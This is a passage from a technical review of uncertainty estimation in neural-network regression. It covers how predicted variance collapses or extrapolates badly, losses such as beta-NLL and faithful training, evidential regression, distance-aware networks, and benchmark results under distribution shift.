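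Clean data make it possible to separate the two kinds of uncertainty more directly. Stirn and colleagues trained networks to compress and reconstruct images of handwritten digits, and to predict a variance for each pixel. They argue that this variance is entirely epistemic, since a model that copied its input would make no error. (If the compressed code is treated as the input, uncertainty about the detail lost in compression is aleatoric, because the code doesn't contain that detail.) They then added noise to a rectangular patch of each image, trained a second network on the noisy images, and subtracted the first network's predicted variance from the second's. The difference recovered the noise they had added.

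The subtraction works because both networks make similar errors, which cancel. It relied on a modified training procedure because networks trained on the ordinary Gaussian NLL reconstructed the digits poorly and predicted high variance to compensate. Stirn and colleagues also applied the idea to laboratory measurements of Cas13, a protein that uses a guide sequence to destroy chosen RNA molecules. Biologists often repeat such measurements, so the researchers trained one model on the individual results and another on their averages. The difference suggested that measurements of the more effective guides are noisier. Averaging a few repeats leaves some noise, so this method probably underestimates the total.

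## Does low predicted variance mean the model knows?

A low predicted variance should indicate clean data and an accurate prediction if the variance equals the noise plus the squared error of the mean. That equality assumes the network had enough training outcomes at or near the input to average over. Without them, the variance can be low at an input unlike any in the training data, or at a familiar input whose noise the network has memorized.

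### Variance outside the training data

The loss evaluates the predicted variance only at the training points, so the variance predicted elsewhere is a by-product of weights fitted to other inputs.

Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Far enough from the data in any fixed direction, every output of such a network changes linearly with distance. If one output is the log variance and it changes by 1 per unit of distance, the predicted variance grows or shrinks by a factor of about 55 over four units. The weights determine whether it grows or shrinks.

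*Reliable training and estimation of variance networks* (Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg, 2019) demonstrates the problem on the curve x·sin(x), with inputs between 0 and 10 and noise whose standard deviation grew from 0.3 to 3.0. Within that input range, a network trained on the Gaussian NLL fitted the mean almost perfectly, but its predicted variance was much too low. Outside the range the mean was poor, and the predicted variance did not rise.

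The low variance within the range may have had a simpler cause. Stirn and Knowles (2021) found in *Variational Variance* that the code for this experiment left out the ½ in front of the log term. The variance that minimises that loss is only half the average squared residual. Correcting the mistake considerably improved the estimates between 0 and 10. The mistake can't account for the behaviour outside the data, because neither version of the loss has a term there.

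An extrapolated mean can also be right by luck. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, argue that epistemic uncertainty should be high even then, because the data cannot establish that the prediction is right. They therefore measure it as the expected excess error across the functions that remain plausible given the data.

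Detlefsen and colleagues' remedy was to build the rise in variance into the network. They place a set of representative points among the training inputs, measure the distance from a new input to the nearest one, and output

(1 − w) σ̂²(x) + w η

Here η is a variance fixed in advance, and the weight w grows with the distance, from about 0.001 at a representative point towards 1 far away. If η is 25 and the network outputs a variance of 0.5, the final variance is 12.75 where w is one half, and it approaches 25 further out. This imitates a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty returns to a preset level away from the data.

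The result is a sensible warning, but the engineer chooses η, and its value contains no information about how wrong the mean is. The output also no longer estimates noise alone. Detlefsen and colleagues accept this. They aim to estimate overall predictive uncertainty, which they call a "lesser but more feasible goal" than separating the two kinds.

They tested the remedy together with three other changes to training and the model. On 10 of 13 standard regression data sets, the combination gave the best log-likelihood on held-out data. On the concrete-strength data, it scored −1.78, compared with −4.23 for an ordinary network with a variance output. But the test points came from the same data sets as the training points, so these scores provide little evidence about extrapolation. When the researchers tried the changes separately on four data sets, two of the other three helped most: training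 on batches of neighbouring points, and replacing the single variance with a distribution over variances. They warn that the method relies on Euclidean distances, which often become uninformative when inputs have many dimensions.

### How the variance collapses on familiar data

If a data set has n outcomes for the same input, and the network's predicted mean there equals their average, the expected squared residual for these outcomes is (n − 1)/n of the noise variance. That is 90% for ten outcomes, 50% for two, and 0% for one.

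Most data sets have only one outcome per input. The network has to predict similar means for similar inputs, so it cannot fit every target exactly, and the residuals usually stay nonzero. But a large network with little regularization can fit every target, including the noise.

At a point with no residual, the loss reduces to ½ log σ̂², which is 0 for a variance of 1, −2.30 for 0.01 and −4.61 for 0.0001. This has no lower bound, so training keeps shrinking the variance. If the true noise has a standard deviation of 1, a new outcome at that input will often miss the prediction by about 1. With a predicted variance of 0.0001, that miss has a loss of about 4,995, and a user would see a predicted standard deviation of 0.01, a hundredth of the true one.

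Training also becomes unstable. Stirn and Knowles explain that the shrinking variance scales up the gradient for the mean, like a growing learning rate. With a variance of 10⁻⁶, a residual of only 0.001 produces a gradient of size 1,000, and one update can throw the mean far off. Standard conditions for convergence require the steps to get smaller as training proceeds.

A network's predicted variance can be too low without collapsing completely. Even if the mean is exactly right, a single normally distributed outcome has a squared residual below the noise variance 68% of the time. Detlefsen and colleagues cite this skew as one reason variance estimates based on few nearby points tend to be too low. They also tested several methods on more than 130 years of daily maximum temperatures, using the spread across years as a reference for the variance on each day. An ordinary variance network, a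 Bayesian network and Monte Carlo dropout all severely underestimated this variance.

### Regularization decides which failure occurs

In the previous section, networks that underfitted the mean predicted too much variance. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, show that regularization can move the same model between that failure and collapse. They use one network for the mean, with weights θ, and another for the precision (one over the variance), with weights φ. Their loss is

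ρ · NLL + (1 − ρ) · [γ‖θ‖² + (1 − γ)‖φ‖²]

The squared norms penalize large weights. The setting ρ controls how much the data count compared with the penalties, and γ divides the penalties between the two networks. Both settings lie between 0 and 1. Raising γ from near 0 to near 1 shifts almost all the regularization from the precision network to the mean network.

They trained networks across a grid of these settings and found five regimes.

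| Regularization | Predicted mean | Predicted variance |
|---|---|---|
| Overwhelms the data | Flat | Constant |
| Strong on the mean, weaker on the precision | Flat | Adapts to the residuals |
| Enough on the mean to stop overfitting, very little on the precision | Leaves large residuals | Matches each residual separately |
| Very weak overall, or very weak on the mean | Passes through the training targets | Almost zero |
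| Balanced | Follows the data without overfitting | Follows the data without overfitting |

Some of the boundaries are sharp, so a small change in the settings can switch a network from predicting a flat mean with high variance to memorizing the training data and predicting almost no variance. Two engineers who train the same architecture on the same data with slightly different settings could therefore reach opposite conclusions about how noisy the data are.

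Regularizing only the mean doesn't prevent collapse, because even a flat predicted mean can pass exactly through a training target. If the precision is flexible enough, one such target lets the loss fall without limit. Wong-Toi and colleagues therefore recommend some penalty on the precision as well.

One test of whether the regimes depend on the architecture replaced the networks with arbitrary smooth functions and penalized the functions' slopes instead of the networks' weights. Numerical solutions showed a similar pattern. In the resulting equations, the strength of each penalty at an input is divided by the density of the data there, so the mean and variance functions both become simpler where data are sparse. A simpler variance function doesn't necessarily predict higher variance, and nothing in the equations raises the variance because data are sparse.

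Their practical advice is to try only settings with ρ = 1 − γ. This diagonal runs from heavy regularization of the mean to almost none, and in their experiments it always crossed the balanced regime. With 20 values for each setting, a full search would train 400 models and the diagonal search 20. They pick the setting with the smallest error in the mean and the setting where the predicted standard deviation comes closest to the absolute residuals, then average the two. (For normal noise the average absolute residual is only 0.80 standard deviations, so this choice favours a variance about a third too low.)

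Wong-Toi and colleagues compared the selected models with networks trained on a modified loss from Seitzer and colleagues. On the yacht data, the selected model had a mean squared error of 0.01 and the baseline had 340. On the power-plant data, the errors were 0.04 and 0.03 respectively. The targets had a variance of about 1, so an error of 340 suggests that training diverged in some runs, which makes the baseline weak. On housing prices, the selected model's error was 1.22, no better than would be expected from always predicting the average. The search reduces the effort of tuning, but someone still has to check that the selected model has learned anything. The paper also states that its models account only for aleatoric uncertainty, so even a balanced fit doesn't show that the predictions are reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

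### What happens to prediction intervals when the data change

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, measured how often 90% prediction intervals contain the true value when test images differ from training images. They compared five common methods, including a single network with a variance output and an ensemble of five such networks. Before testing, they adjusted each method's intervals so that exactly 90% of the validation targets fell inside.

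One task was to count cells in synthetic microscope images. When the training and test images had the same range of counts, all five methods produced intervals that contained the true count for very close to 90% of the test images. Gustafsson and colleagues then trained on images with 50 to 150 cells and tested on images with 1 to 200. The single network's intervals contained the true count for about 54% of the test images, and the ensemble's for about 59%.

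The average understates how often the intervals missed on unfamiliar images. If the test counts were evenly spread, about half lay outside the training range. If the ensemble's intervals contained the true count for 90% of the images inside that range, they contained it for only about 27% of the images outside it.

No method's intervals contained the true value 90% of the time on any of six sets of real images. Coverage was still fairly high, at 82% to 89%, when the test images were satellite pictures from other African countries or brain scans from other patients. It was lower, between 60% and 80%, on heart images when the models were trained on the smaller volume at the end of a contraction and tested on the larger volume just before one. For tissue samples from another hospital, most methods had coverage of only 55% to 70%.

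The researchers also checked whether the predicted variance could identify inputs to distrust. They discarded test images whose variance was higher than that of 95% of the validation images. On the synthetic tasks, this barely improved the coverage of the intervals for the remaining images, so low variance gave little protection against images unlike those in training.

These were networks of moderate size on images of 64 × 64 pixels, but Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (October 2026) found similar failures on engineering data in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*. They evaluated 12 methods on seven data sets, with 95% intervals, and made the test data increasingly different from the training data. In the hardest condition, for example, models had to predict the strength of concrete older than any training specimen, or correct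 an air-quality sensor in winter after training on warmer months.

Some of the methods used conformal prediction, which sets interval widths from errors on held-out data. It guarantees the stated coverage only if new cases are statistically interchangeable with the held-out ones. On test data like the training data, the conformal methods' intervals contained at least 94.6% of outcomes on every data set. In the hardest condition, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always give an interval, and Lawal and colleagues found no systematic difference in how the methods ranked. The remaining method could abstain, and did so for 85% of cases on average.

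Ensembles still ranked their errors correctly in these tests but underestimated how large they were. Gaussian processes sometimes reached full coverage, but with intervals twice as wide as the target's range. Tuning did not help, because improvements on familiar validation data were almost uncorrelated (0.04) with improvements in the hardest condition. Wong-Toi and colleagues' search also selects settings on familiar data, so it would probably have the same problem.

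### Evidential regression

Kendall and Gal needed 50 passes through the network to estimate epistemic uncertainty, and left open whether a faster method was possible. In 2020, Amini and colleagues proposed deep evidential regression, which estimates both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in one pass. Detlefsen and colleagues had already trained a network to output a distribution over variances. Amini and colleagues' network outputs a joint distribution over the mean and the variance, specified by four numbers, m, ν, α and β.

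The predicted mean is m. The aleatoric estimate is the average variance under this distribution, β/(α − 1), and the epistemic estimate is the variance of the unknown mean, β/(ν(α − 1)). The epistemic estimate is therefore the aleatoric estimate divided by ν. Similarly, the average of ν repeated measurements, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/ν, so ν acts as a number of imaginary observations.

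Training uses the probability of each observed outcome, averaged over all possible means and variances. The result is a Student's t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal. Its shape depends on α, and its width depends on β and ν only through β(1 + ν)/ν. Different pairs of β and ν can therefore produce the same distribution.

The table shows three such pairs, all with α = 2 and β(1 + ν)/ν = 2.

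| ν | β | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total variance | 2ν + α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.82 | 0.18 | 2 | 22 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1.82 | 2 | 2.2 |

No amount of data can distinguish these rows by their likelihood. The data determine the total, but its division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, which the method is meant to provide, is arbitrary. Meinert and colleagues raised this objection, and *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) notes that models with different epistemic estimates can reach identical losses.

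Amini and colleagues add a penalty to the likelihood, equal to the absolute residual multiplied by 2ν + α, so that large errors discourage high values of ν. The penalty does favour one row over the others, but on a poor basis, because with any nonzero residual it is lowest when ν is smallest. If a network could set the four numbers freely at each input, the best solution would move ν towards zero and label all the variance epistemic, even for pure noise and unlimited data. In a real network, the values presumably depend on the weight of the penalty, when training stops, and how the outputs at different inputs constrain one another.

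Jürgens and colleagues judge epistemic estimates against how much a model's predictions vary across repeated training samples, which a single data set does not directly show. *Position* summarizes work by Meinert, Jürgens and their colleagues, and a related analysis by Bengs and colleagues, as showing that regularization tightly controls epistemic estimates and that they are meaningful only in a relative sense.

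ν could still help an engineer decide which cases a person should examine first, if it tends to be lower on unfamiliar inputs. But adding the aleatoric and epistemic parts, or comparing the epistemic part with a tolerance in metres, requires the right scale. Training also constrains ν only at the training inputs, so it can extrapolate as badly as σ̂² does. Some later designs supply the missing information from outside the likelihood. For example, Gillis and Trappenberg list Posterior Networks, a classifier that relates its evidence to the density of the training data.

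### Distance-aware networks

The distance between a new input and the training inputs could also be used to estimate epistemic uncertainty. This distance is most useful when measured between the features that the hidden layers compute. But ordinary training doesn't require a network to preserve differences that don't affect its training predictions. If the strange object on the road produces the same features as a familiar lorry, any output computed from those features alone will also be the same, including an uncertainty estimate.

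Liu and colleagues' spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) changes both the hidden layers and the output layer. It uses residual layers, which add a learned correction g(x) to their input x. Spectral normalization limits how far a weight matrix can stretch any vector, and so limits how quickly g can change. If g changes by at most a fraction c of the distance between two inputs, with c below 1, then

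(1 − c)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖(x + g(x)) − (x′ + g(x′))‖ ≤ (1 + c)‖x − x′‖

The layer can't map two different inputs to the same features, because the correction is too small to cancel the distance between them.

SNGP's output layer is an approximate Gaussian process, whose variance grows with distance from the training features. For example, if an exact Gaussian process has a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.01 and a single training point, the variance of its predicted function is 1 − exp(−d²)/1.01, where d is the distance from that point in units of a chosen length scale. The variance is 0.01 at the training point, 0.64 at a distance of 1, and more than 0.999 at a distance of 3. SNGP approximates this calculation with a fixed set of random features and a normal distribution over the last layer's weights, so it needs only one pass through the hidden layers.

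With fixed hyperparameters, the formula for the variance of a Gaussian process regression includes the training inputs but not the targets, so the variance doesn't depend on how well the model fits the targets. It can therefore be low throughout a region where data are plentiful but the mean is biased, as in the flat fit to Seitzer and colleagues' sine wave.

The guarantee for the hidden layers is also limited. With c = 0.5, each layer may halve a distance, so ten layers may shrink it about a thousandfold. The original distance is between raw inputs, so two photographs of the same street at noon and at dusk can be further apart in pixel values than two that differ only by a small obstacle.

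SNGP was one of the two methods that came closest to the known uncertainty in Wizgall and colleagues' tests, which used real inputs with synthetic targets. Gustafsson and colleagues tested a related approach on regression with real images and real targets. They fitted a mixture of four normal distributions to the features of the training images and declined to predict for test images whose features fell in regions of low density.

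On the cell-counting task with unfamiliar counts, rejecting images with unfamiliar features raised the single network's coverage from 54% to 89%. The method kept 54% of the images, close to the expected share with familiar counts. On the heart images, it rejected 29% of the cases but raised coverage only from 73% to 75%. Those figures imply that the original intervals contained the true volume for about 68% of the rejected images, compared with 75% of the rest, so unfamiliar features were a poor guide to which intervals would fail on this task. Gustafsson and colleagues could not explain why the results differed between synthetic and real images, though they suggest that real images may need a better model of the density.

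## Can a different training loss correct the problem?

Dividing each residual by the predicted variance can stop a network from learning points it is able to fit. Several losses weaken that division or remove it when training the mean. They can make the mean much more accurate, which also removes the error that a bad fit adds to the predicted variance. But these losses still train the variance on the network's residuals, whatever caused them.

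### β-NLL

Seitzer and colleagues proposed a loss called β-NLL to fix the failure they had found on the sine curve. It multiplies each point's Gaussian NLL by a power of the predicted standard deviation, with β between 0 and 1:

σ̂^(2β) · [ (y − μ̂)²/(2σ̂²) + ½ log σ̂² ]

At each training step, the program computes the factor σ̂^(2β) from the current prediction and then treats it as a constant when it calculates the slopes. This is called stopping the gradient. The factor changes how strongly a point moves the outputs, but training cannot lower the loss by changing the factor itself. With r for the residual and v for the predicted variance, the slopes are

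∂L/∂μ̂ = −r/v^(1−β)

∂L/∂v = (v − r²)/(2v^(2−β))

With β = 0, these are the slopes of the Gaussian NLL. With β = 1, the variance drops out of the first slope, so the mean receives the same gradient as under squared error. The table shows how strongly two points influence the mean.

| β | Residual 1, variance 1 | Residual 10, variance 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 |

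Setting β = 0.5 divides the residual by the standard deviation instead of the variance. If each variance matches its squared residual, every point then pulls equally hard. In the half-fitted sine wave, the Gaussian NLL made the fitted part pull nearly 30 times as hard as the flat part. With β = 0.5 both parts would pull equally hard, and with β = 1 the flat part would pull harder.

The gradient has to stop at the factor because the loss would otherwise have the wrong minimum. For β = 1, the loss would be ½ v log v + r²/2, which is lowest at a variance v of about 0.37 for any residual r, so the predicted variance would not depend on the data.

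The β-NLL value does not measure how good a model is, because the factor keeps changing during training. Seitzer and colleagues recommend monitoring the ordinary Gaussian NLL instead. *Halo* (2026), which uses β-NLL for forecasting, likewise requires the full NLL when comparing models on validation data.

Weakening the division reduces precision where the noise is real. For the two instruments with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5 metres, inverse-variance weights (β = 0) gave a combined reading with a standard deviation of 0.098 metres, and equal weights (β = 1) gave 0.25. Setting β = 0.5 gives weights of 10 and 2 and a standard deviation of 0.118 metres, which keeps most of the precision gained from inverse-variance weighting.

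A larger β protects less well against a systematic error in the noisy data. In the example of a single correction for matt and shiny surfaces, the unreliable shiny readings shift the correction by 0.03 metres with β = 0, 0.27 metres with β = 0.5 and 1.5 metres with β = 1.

### Better means and better likelihoods

Networks trained with β = 0.5 or β = 1 fitted the sine curve without difficulty across a range of network sizes and learning rates. Seitzer and colleagues also tested β-NLL on a curve with real heteroscedastic noise, where it learned almost the same variances as the Gaussian NLL within the training range.

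They then compared losses on ObjectSlide and the robot-arm task, using the best settings for each loss. Log-likelihood measures how probable the held-out outcomes were under the whole predicted distribution, and higher is better.

| Loss | ObjectSlide RMS error | ObjectSlide log-likelihood | Robot-arm RMS error | Robot-arm log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian NLL | 0.0192 | 7.97 | 0.00163 | 18.72 |
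| β-NLL, β = 0.5 | 0.0064 | 9.28 | 0.00096 | 24.68 |
| β-NLL, β = 1 | 0.0074 | 6.58 | 0.00102 | 21.32 |
| Squared error | 0.0068 | none | 0.00103 | none |
| Student-t | 0.0155 | 11.30 | 0.00117 | 30.44 |

On ObjectSlide, β = 0.5 cut the RMS error by two thirds and matched training with squared error to within the variation between runs. It also improved the likelihood on both tasks. But the Student-t loss, which replaces the normal distribution with a Student's t, had the best likelihood on both, although its means were less accurate.

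The same split appeared on 12 standard regression data sets from the UCI repository. On RMS error, squared error was statistically tied for best on all 12, β = 0.5 on 7, and the Gaussian NLL and the Student-t loss on 5 each. On likelihood, the Student-t loss was tied for best on 10, β = 0.5 on 5, and the Gaussian NLL on 3.

A loss can make the mean more accurate but worsen the likelihood. For depth estimation on NYUv2, β = 0.5 reduced the RMS error from 0.385 to 0.379 metres, but the log-likelihood fell from −4.52 to −7.50. The likelihood also depends on the variance, and a few points whose predicted variance is far too small can lower it a lot. A robot that acts only on the predicted position needs the accurate mean, but a system that relies on the width of a predicted range may do better with the loss that gives the higher likelihood.

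Results for a single data set can depend heavily on the training setup. On the yacht data, Seitzer and colleagues measured an average RMS error of 2.35 with β = 0.5 and 1.22 with the Gaussian NLL, with large variation between runs. Stirn and colleagues used the same data with scaled targets and a different network, and found a lower error with β = 0.5 (0.023) than with the Gaussian NLL (0.657).

β-NLL is still in use. *Patch2Loc* (2025), a method for finding brain lesions, adopts β = 0.5 because the ordinary NLL can converge to poor solutions.

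### Student-t losses and priors on the variance

A Student-t distribution is what results from averaging normal distributions whose precision (one over the variance) is uncertain and follows a gamma distribution. For a scale s and k degrees of freedom, which set how heavy the tails are, the loss without its constant is

½(k + 1) log(1 + r²/(ks²)) + log s

and the pull on the mean is (k + 1)r/(ks² + r²). With k = 3 and s = 1, a residual of 10 has a loss of 7.1, compared with 50 for a normal distribution with a variance of 1. An underestimated variance therefore costs much less. Seitzer and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the high likelihoods: these models remain uncertain about the variance, which helps when their estimate of it is wrong.

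The formula for the pull also suggests why the means were less accurate. With the same k and s, a residual of 1 has a pull of 1 and a residual of 10 has a pull of 0.39. The loss gives less weight to large residuals even before the network raises the scale. This is useful for outliers, but harmful when the residuals come from collisions that a robot's model still has to learn.

A Student-t distribution also has no finite variance when k is 2 or less. A network trained this way can assign high probability to the outcomes without giving a usable value for the aleatoric term in Kendall and Gal's formula.

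Stirn and Knowles kept the gamma distribution over the precision but added a penalty for departing from a prior. The penalty keeps rising as the precision grows, so a suitable prior can prevent the variance from collapsing, and some priors also limit how large the variance can get. Each data point has its own precision and its own penalty, so the prior keeps its influence as the data set grows, whereas priors on shared parameters usually lose theirs.

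In this loss, the pull on the mean is the residual times the average precision. The network can still discount points it has not learned, but only as far as the prior allows, so the choice of prior matters a lot. Seitzer and colleagues tested a prior that mixes a fixed set of gamma distributions in proportions that depend on the input. On ObjectSlide, it gave the lowest RMS error of any method, 0.0039, but a log-likelihood of only 3.79. When training also adjusted the gamma distributions, the log-likelihood rose to 10.13, but the RMS error rose to 0.0280, worse than with the plain Gaussian NLL.

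Priors helped most on small data sets such as concrete strength, where they were at least as accurate as β-NLL, probably because they reduce overfitting. But they are harder to implement, and one version roughly doubled the training time.

### Faithful training

Setting β = 1 gives the mean output the gradient of squared error, but the variance can still affect the mean indirectly. Most networks compute both outputs from shared hidden layers, so training the variance also changes the features that the mean depends on.

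Stirn and colleagues block both routes by multiplying the gradient for the mean by the predicted variance, which cancels the division, and by stopping the variance's gradient before it reaches the shared layers. The variance output can then use the shared features but cannot change them. As a result, the mean receives exactly the same updates as it would in a network with no variance output, provided both networks start from the same weights and see the data in the same order. They call this property faithfulness.

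On the data with two isolated points, β = 0.5 did not fully solve the problem, while β = 1 and faithful training fitted both points. On the naval propulsion data, the RMS error was 0.533 with the Gaussian NLL, 0.159 with β = 0.5, 0.026 with β = 1 and 0.025 with faithful training. Making only one of the two changes left the error above 0.2.

The likelihood results are weaker than Stirn and colleagues' summary suggests. Faithful training won or tied on all 11 UCI data sets, but the count excludes any model whose mean was significantly less accurate than the mean-only network's. On the Boston housing data, faithful training had a log-likelihood of −17.4, compared with −2.04 for the Gaussian NLL. A network can predict the mean accurately and still output a variance that is far too small at some points.

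Faithful training also limits accuracy, because its mean can never be more accurate than one trained with squared error. Where the noise varies, giving noisy points less weight can produce a more accurate mean. In one set of measurements of the protein Cas13, the mean-only network and faithful training both had an RMS error of 0.294, while β-NLL with β = 0.5 had 0.286. On averages of the repeated measurements, the errors were 0.279 and 0.272. These gains are small, but they are consistent with some measurements being noisier than others and β-NLL giving the noisier ones less weight.

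### Natural parameters

Immer and colleagues proposed in 2023 to change the network's outputs instead of the loss. The network predicts the two natural parameters of the normal distribution, η₁ = μ̂/σ̂² and η₂ = −1/(2σ̂²), and the mean and variance follow from them:

μ̂ = −η₁/(2η₂), σ̂² = −1/(2η₂)

The loss is still the Gaussian NLL, so it has the same minimum. But its slopes with respect to η₁ and η₂ no longer involve dividing by the variance. The slope with respect to η₁ is μ̂ − y, and the slope with respect to η₂ is μ̂² + σ̂² − y².

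The predicted mean still depends on the variance, because the network computes it as μ̂ = η₁σ̂². A change of 0.1 in η₁ moves the mean by 0.1 where the variance is 1 and by 10 where it is 100. The mean can therefore change quickly at poorly fitted points instead of getting stuck. It could also overshoot where the predicted variance is large, and later tests gave mixed results.

### Fitting the mean first

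The oldest remedy is to train the mean before the variance. Nix and Weigend did this in 1994 with separate halves of the data, and Detlefsen and colleagues spent the first half of training on the mean alone. Stirn and colleagues object that this requires deciding when the mean has converged, and that stopping too early can give poor results. If the two outputs have separate networks, the variance network also has to relearn features the mean network already found.

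Another difficulty is that residuals on the training data are too small, because each target has influenced the prediction it is compared with. If a network predicts the average of ten outcomes at one input, their squared residuals average 0.9 times the noise variance, but the squared error on a new outcome at that input averages 1.1 times the noise variance.

*Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (Regier, 2026) removes this influence without giving up half the data. The method divides the training data into ten parts and trains ten mean networks with squared error, each on nine of the parts. Each network then predicts the part it was not trained on. The residuals from these predictions serve as training data for the variance.

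Regier applied this to inference from simulations, where a network estimates the hidden quantities that produced a simulated observation. In one run of the standard method, which trains mean and variance together, the mean improved for 337 passes through the data while the calibration of the variance steadily got worse. Early stopping selected pass 278 as a compromise, when the mean was still improving and the variance was already too small.

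To measure calibration, Regier divided each squared error on test data by the predicted variance and averaged the results, so a score of 1 is correct and a higher score means overconfidence. On a problem with 200 hidden quantities and 10,000 training examples, the standard method with a Gaussian output scored 1.095 and the new method 0.994. On a harder problem of the same size, the scores were 1.505 and 1.007. The new method also had more accurate means and higher likelihoods on every test problem.

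An ablation supports Regier's explanation. Fitting the second stage to ordinary training residuals left the mean unchanged but raised the score to about 1.15. Regier also reports that β-NLL and a loss that stops gradients had little effect. Both still compare the mean with the targets it was trained on, so neither addresses this cause of overconfidence.

The largest practical test was to reconstruct images of distant galaxies distorted by gravity, using a more flexible distribution than the normal distribution. The mean squared error fell from 0.124 to 0.050 and the calibration score from 1.196 to 1.025, but training took about an hour instead of seven and a half minutes. The advantage was negligible with only two hidden quantities, and Regier does not expect an advantage when simulations are fast enough to generate new examples for every training step.

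### A comparison on atmospheric data

The best loss can also depend on how the training data were chosen. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found this in *CAAL*, which compared most of these losses on one task. Their networks predicted how evenly chemical species are mixed across airborne particles, using simulated data. Labels for such problems are hard to obtain, so the researchers started with a small labelled set and added more examples over 20 rounds.

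Jiang and colleagues also proposed a loss between β = 1 and faithful training. Squared error trains the mean, and the Gaussian NLL trains the variance without directly changing the mean output. Unlike in faithful training, the variance can still affect the shared layers, but its influence is reduced to a tenth.

The table gives the best R² (the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictions explain) from any round. The columns are three ways of choosing new examples. Jiang and colleagues' own rule favours inputs with high ensemble disagreement and low predicted noise.

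| Training loss | Their own rule | Ensemble disagreement only | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian NLL | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| β-NLL, β = 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| β-NLL, β = 1 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Faithful | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Natural parameters | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

The new loss did best with the rule it was designed for. With randomly chosen examples, the Gaussian NLL was as good as any alternative, so this task shows little sign of the failure that β-NLL was meant to fix. Natural parameters did much worse than the rest in all three columns, but Jiang and colleagues used the same tuned settings for every loss, which may not have suited natural parameters.

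*Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) calls the weak updates at high predicted variance "optimization laziness" and proposes separating the two outputs for data in which some target values are rare. Jiang and colleagues' results are a reason to test any new loss against both squared error and the Gaussian NLL before adopting it.

### What the variance still measures

For any β, the average gradient of β-NLL with respect to the variance is zero when the variance equals the average squared residual, so the variance's target is still the noise plus the squared error of the mean. Faithful training gives the variance the same target. Both losses remove false noise only by making the mean more accurate, as on the sine wave. They can't correct a mean that is wrong because the network is too small or the data are too sparse.

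Regier proves that the same holds for residuals on held-out data. Holding data out corrects a variance that is too low because of overfitting, but it doesn't separate noise from bias.

These losses also don't constrain the predicted variance at inputs unlike the training data, so it can still be small for the strange object on the road.

A loss that trains well can even make aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty estimates harder to tell apart. Wizgall and colleagues chose natural parameters for their reported stability and tested them on data with known true uncertainties. For a deep ensemble, the correlation between the two estimates rose from 0.36 to 0.53, while the true correlation was about 0.42. It also rose for networks trained on resampled data, from 0.35 to 0.55, but fell slightly for Monte Carlo dropout, from 0.50 to 0.48.

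## Do current methods keep the two kinds apart?

A method keeps aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty apart if one estimate tracks noise in the outcomes and the other tracks gaps in what the model has learned. The easiest check is whether the two estimates rise and fall together across inputs. Some correlation is natural because noisy inputs can also be rare, so only correlation beyond that counts as entanglement. In 2022, Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo examined how the two estimates interact. Wizgall and colleagues list that work among several indirect tests, and a much larger test followed in 2024.

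### Correlations on ImageNet

Mucsányi and colleagues trained 18 methods on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The entropy split requires a range of class probabilities for each image instead of a single set, and twelve of the methods produce one. These twelve include Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles, SNGP and Kendall and Gal's own classifier. For each of them, the researchers measured the rank correlation between its aleatoric and epistemic estimates, which is 1 if both estimates put the images in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

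The correlation between the epistemic and aleatoric estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods. On CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them. Sorting the images by epistemic uncertainty would give nearly the same order as sorting them by aleatoric uncertainty.

ImageNet itself accounts for part of the correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates. It has fewer images in the regions where labels are ambiguous, so models have less to learn from where the noise is greatest. To estimate the size of this effect, Mucsányi's team treated disagreement among human annotators as the true aleatoric uncertainty and correlated it with the models' epistemic estimates. The correlation was at most 0.45. This figure is rough, because any aleatoric uncertainty included in the epistemic estimates would raise it and noise in the annotators' labels would lower it. Still, for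 every method, the correlation between its own two estimates was higher by at least 0.33.

The arithmetic of the entropy split probably explains some of the gap. Suppose two passes of a two-class classifier give the first class log-odds of −0.5 and 0.5. The probabilities are 0.38 and 0.62, the average entropy is 0.96 bits, and the mutual information is 0.044 bits. If the log-odds are 3.5 and 4.5 instead, the probabilities are 0.97 and 0.99, the average entropy is 0.14 bits, and the mutual information is 0.003 bits. The log-odds differ by the same amount in both cases, but both estimates are far smaller when the classifier is confident. Over a mixture of easy and hard images, both will therefore tend to fall as the classifier's confidence rises. Kendall and Gal's regression formula has no such link, because the mean and the variance are separate outputs.

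Mucsányi and colleagues paired two specialised estimators and found a correlation of only 0.15 between their estimates. For epistemic uncertainty they used the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. For aleatoric uncertainty they used an ordinary classifier's own uncertainty. The Mahalanobis method detected artificially corrupted images better than any other method they tested, and its estimates were unrelated to annotator disagreement.

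The pairing shows that the two estimates need not agree on ImageNet, but a low correlation is easy to achieve, since even random numbers would produce one. The Mahalanobis method was also trained on the test corruptions at the same severity, and its advantage disappeared at the next severity level. Nearly every method's aleatoric estimates had a correlation of 0.37 to 0.46 with annotator disagreement, and no method stood out.

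### Data with known uncertainty

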